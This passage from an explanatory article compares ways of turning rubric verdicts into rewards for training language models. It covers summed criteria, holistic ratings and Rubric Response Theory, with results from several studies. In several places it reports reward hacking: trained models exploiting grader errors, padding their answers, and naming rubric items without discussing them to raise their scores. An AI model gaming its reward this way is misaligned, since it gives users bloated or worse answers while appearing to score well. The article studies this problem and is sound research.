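Facts can interact too. One sample rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives a dose of 780 mEq of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. An answer that applies the formula correctly and recommends the full 780 mEq would still earn at least 1.7 of the 5.3 available points under the paper's weights for summing, because it uses the right formula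 and the patient's data. A doctor would probably give it no credit, since the dose is harmful despite the correct arithmetic. A gate on the safe dose would fix this case, but only because the rubric's writer had already identified the danger.

### Scores that rise and fall together

If accurate notices were nearly always warm too, one score would rank them almost as well as two. The second score would still need a grader, and the small differences between the scores would be mostly grading errors. Methods that normalize each score separately, such as GDPO, could then magnify those errors. Duplicate criteria also distort the weights. A rubric that asks for a friendly tone, a warm greeting and welcoming language counts nearly the same quality three times. In the medical rubrics behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 11.3% of the criteria were duplicates.

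*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (September 2026), from researchers at Microsoft and the University of British Columbia, measures this overlap. The researchers predicted whether a reply met each criterion from its verdicts on the other criteria. When one reply met a criterion and another didn't, the predictions ranked the two correctly 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So criteria in the same rubric tend to agree, but each still provides a good deal of information that the others don't.

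The overlap also depends on which replies the designer measures. Across the library's notices A, B, C and D, the correlation between checks passed and warmth is 0.28, but without D it is −0.94. Measuring the correlation among good replies is safer, because the reward will soon be used to choose between those during training.

### What each added criterion costs

At every training step, the Microsoft team had GPT-5.5 judge eight replies to each of 32 prompts on every criterion separately. With a rubric of 20 criteria, that would take 5,120 verdicts per step, while one overall score per reply would take 256. Judging was the slowest part of the step in every setting the team measured. Judging only half the criteria cut judging time by about 49% and total step time by 24–29%.

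A judge can also return all its verdicts in one call, as ProRubric's training judge does. That avoids rereading the reply for every criterion, though the verdicts may then influence one another.

Each added criterion gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. When GPT-5.5 gave three independent verdicts on the same criterion and reply, its verdicts differed from the consensus 1.27% of the time. If these differences were independent across criteria, about 32% of replies graded on 30 criteria would receive at least one such verdict. Random errors partly cancel when the verdicts are summed, but a longer list also gives the model being trained more of the judge's consistent errors to exploit.

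Removing criteria from the list can also hurt performance. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model trained only on the criteria labelled essential scored 34.9% on a HealthBench subset, compared with 37.2% for one trained on the full rubric.

### Rubrics as Rewards: summing the items or rating the whole

The Scale AI team behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, first released in July 2025, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, working from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. GPT-4o-mini then graded 16 replies per prompt. The team compared several ways of turning its judgement into a reward:

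| Method | What the judge reads besides the prompt and reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rating | Nothing | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| Rating with reference | A reference answer | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| Explicit aggregation | The rubric's criteria, each judged independently | Weighted share of criteria met |
| Implicit aggregation | The whole rubric, with its labels | One rating from 1 to 10 |

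For explicit aggregation, the team set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. *Rubrics as Rewards* reports that the best rubric method beat the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 would count as 31%. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more trustworthy because that test has right answers. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also graded the HealthBench replies, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would score well there too.

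The team also tried summing scores on the same four equally weighted criteria for every prompt (correct, complete, concise and useful), but this did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

Another experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, helps to show where the improvement came from:

| Guidance for the judge | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
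|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric, rated as a whole | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the model that wrote the rubric saw the reference answer, while the judge saw only the rubric. The rise from 23.9% to 35.9% is a relative gain of 50%, larger than the headline figure, probably because the training and test prompts came from the same collection. But showing the judge a reference answer with no rubric produced 7.8 of the 12 points. Rubrics written by people reached 34.8%, about as good as the best synthetic ones. A library that already has a good notice for each kind of event could give the judge that notice before spending time on a rubric.

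The importance labels made little difference. The model scored 38.8% without them and 37.2% with the full rubric. What looks like the same full-rubric setup scored 35.9% in the previous table, so a difference of a point or two may be chance.

### Small judges

The team also trained models with judges of different sizes, using either a plain rating or one rating based on the whole rubric. These are the trained models' scores in medicine:

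| Judge | Plain rating | Rating with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |
| Qwen-32B | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen-14B | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 22.0% | 26.7% |

The smallest judge gained most from the rubric, but the 14B judge gained almost nothing. With the rubric, the 7B judge produced a better model than either of the larger Qwen judges did. These uneven results suggest that chance differences between runs are as large as some of the gains. The paper also concludes that rubrics make results more consistent across judges, but the range narrowed only from 3.4 points to 2.9.

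A direct test of the judges gives better support. The team took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved and had o3 make a worse version of each. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric, and the smaller judges improved most. In all these comparisons the judge reads the rubric and gives one score, so the results don't show whether small judges do even better when they grade each item separately.

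### A middle course

Implicit aggregation is a middle option between a plain rating and a sum of separate scores. Someone still writes out each criterion, so the judge knows what to look for and other people can dispute the list. The judge is then told to "consider all rubrics holistically" and gives one overall rating, so it can rate the answer that recommends 780 mEq low even if its arithmetic is good. But the designer no longer controls the exact weights and has no record of which criteria the answer met.

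*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a cleaner comparison between summing scores for separate criteria and weighing the criteria together, because the medical criteria, judge and training algorithm stayed the same. One version summed the judge's verdicts on each criterion. In another, the judge read the list of criteria and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length in characters |
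|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Item verdicts, summed | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Whole list, one rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

The single rating recovered 38% of the appropriateness lost under the sum (10.7 of 28.1 points), and coverage also rose. All three runs scored between 36.6 and 36.8. With a model twice the size, appropriateness was 47.6 under the single rating and 29.5 under the sum.

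The researchers' edits to the untrained model's answers suggest why one overall score can work better. Adding a needless, high-risk test hardly changed the summed rubric score but lowered the single rating by 4.5 points out of 100, probably because the judge could apply medical knowledge that the rubric left out. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the single rating by 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 for the summed score. A paraphrase raised the single rating by almost as much, 1.0 points. But deleting the key advice lowered the single rating by only 1.2 points, so the judge could still miss something important when it rated the whole answer.

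Results in other fields, scored on the study's general criteria, varied:

| Field | Untrained | Item verdicts, summed | Whole list, one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 45.6 | 38.5 | 43.8 |
| Science | 52.2 | 41.0 | 42.8 |
| Writing (one run) | 38.9 | 58.4 | 66.0 |

The researchers suspect that science criteria, which often require a full derivation, are too much for a judge to assess all at once. In writing, the single rating did better than ProRubric, which scored 64.1 in the matching run. This would make sense if good writing depends on how its parts fit together, but one run graded by a language model is weak evidence.

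A single score also needs enough levels. When the researchers merged the medical list into one pass-or-fail criterion, appropriateness was 36.9, but about two-thirds of the groups of replies had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. Coverage was lower, at 33.5.

### Rubric Response Theory

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* keeps the separate verdicts but treats them as evidence about a single underlying quality. The method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), borrows from the statistics of exams, where each answer is a clue to a student's ability. It gives each criterion two parameters:

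P(reply meets the criterion) = Φ(a × (z − b))

Here z is the reply's quality, and b is the criterion's difficulty, the quality at which a reply has an even chance of passing. The discrimination, a, is always positive and determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, and the team keeps updating it during training.

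RRT starts from the assumption that most replies have a quality near zero, finds the z that best explains a reply's whole pattern of verdicts, and uses that z as the reward. Suppose a rubric has an easy, a medium and a hard criterion, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, a discrimination of 1 for each, and a starting variance of 1 for z:

| Criteria met | Share met | RRT reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 2/3 | 0.34 |
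| Medium and hard | 2/3 | 0.25 |
| Hard only | 1/3 | −0.25 |
| Easy only | 1/3 | −0.34 |

An equal-weight sum gives the top two replies the same reward. RRT scores the second slightly lower because failing an easy criterion is surprising in an otherwise good reply. Among the weak replies, RRT scores the one that passes a hard criterion higher, because that pass is surprising.

The team trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics. The model earned an average of 70.0% of rubric points before training, 73.8% after ordinary GRPO, 74.7% after POW3R and 75.5% after RRT. RRT's gain over GRPO was larger, between 2.8 and 5.6 points, on medical and science criteria that were hard for the untrained model. With other starting models, RRT met nearly the same share of criteria as GRPO, 0.2 points less with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points more with Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from one training run.

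The reduction in judge calls may matter more. RRT estimates how much each unjudged criterion would reveal about the current replies, so it can pick the most informative ones to judge. With half the criteria judged, it earned 73.9% of the points, about the same as GRPO with all of them judged. GRPO with a random half earned 71.4%.

### When there is no single quality

RRT assumes that every criterion becomes easier to meet as quality rises. This assumption is reasonable for a rubric that tests one skill, such as solving a chemistry problem, but it fails for notices A and C, where the accurate notice is flat and the warm one is half wrong. If warmer notices tend to contain more mistakes, warmth and accuracy can't both become more likely as a single z increases.

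The method would probably treat the conflict as noise. A criterion that disagrees with the rest looks like weak evidence of the shared quality, so it tends to get a low discrimination and little influence. With four factual checks and one item for warmth, warmth is the outlier. Discrimination measures how well a criterion reveals the shared quality, not how much anyone cares about it. The team suggests using several underlying qualities for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

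RRT doesn't solve the story-hour problem either. Meeting one more criterion always raises its reward, so it can't detect a mismatched opening and ending unless a criterion covers the mismatch.

### Choosing a single score

A single score is likely to be the better choice under these conditions:

- Readers who compare whole replies agree with one another, and the separate scores don't predict their choices well.
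- The separate scores still rise and fall together when the designer looks only at good replies.
- Anything that must not be traded away, such as a correct date, has its own check outside the score.
- Nobody will need to change the balance between criteria later.

The library could test the first condition by asking several readers to rank 50 notices that pass every check. If the readers agree but a weighted sum of warmth, clarity and rhythm predicts their rankings poorly, they are responding to something the list leaves out. If the sum predicts the rankings well, the separate scores miss little of what readers respond to and are easier to inspect than one overall score.

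The main objection to a single score is that nobody can audit it item by item. An overall verdict can hide a fault that the judge would recognize if asked. In the science comparisons in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred the answers of the model trained on the summed rubric. But when asked whether answers avoided unnecessary material, it passed at most 1% of those it had preferred, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's answers. A model trained on the overall preference would learn to pad its answers, and the reward would not reveal the padding.

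A single score also brings back the biases of ordinary reward models, which tend to favour length and a polished style. Giving the judge a checklist doesn't remove them. The model trained on the single medical rating still wrote replies more than three times as long as the untrained model's, even though the researchers penalized very long replies in every version.

A designer can keep part of the audit by training on the overall score and having the judge grade the separate criteria on a sample of replies. With 256 replies per step and a rubric of 20 criteria, grading one reply in 20 on every criterion would take about 256 extra verdicts, as many as the overall scores require.
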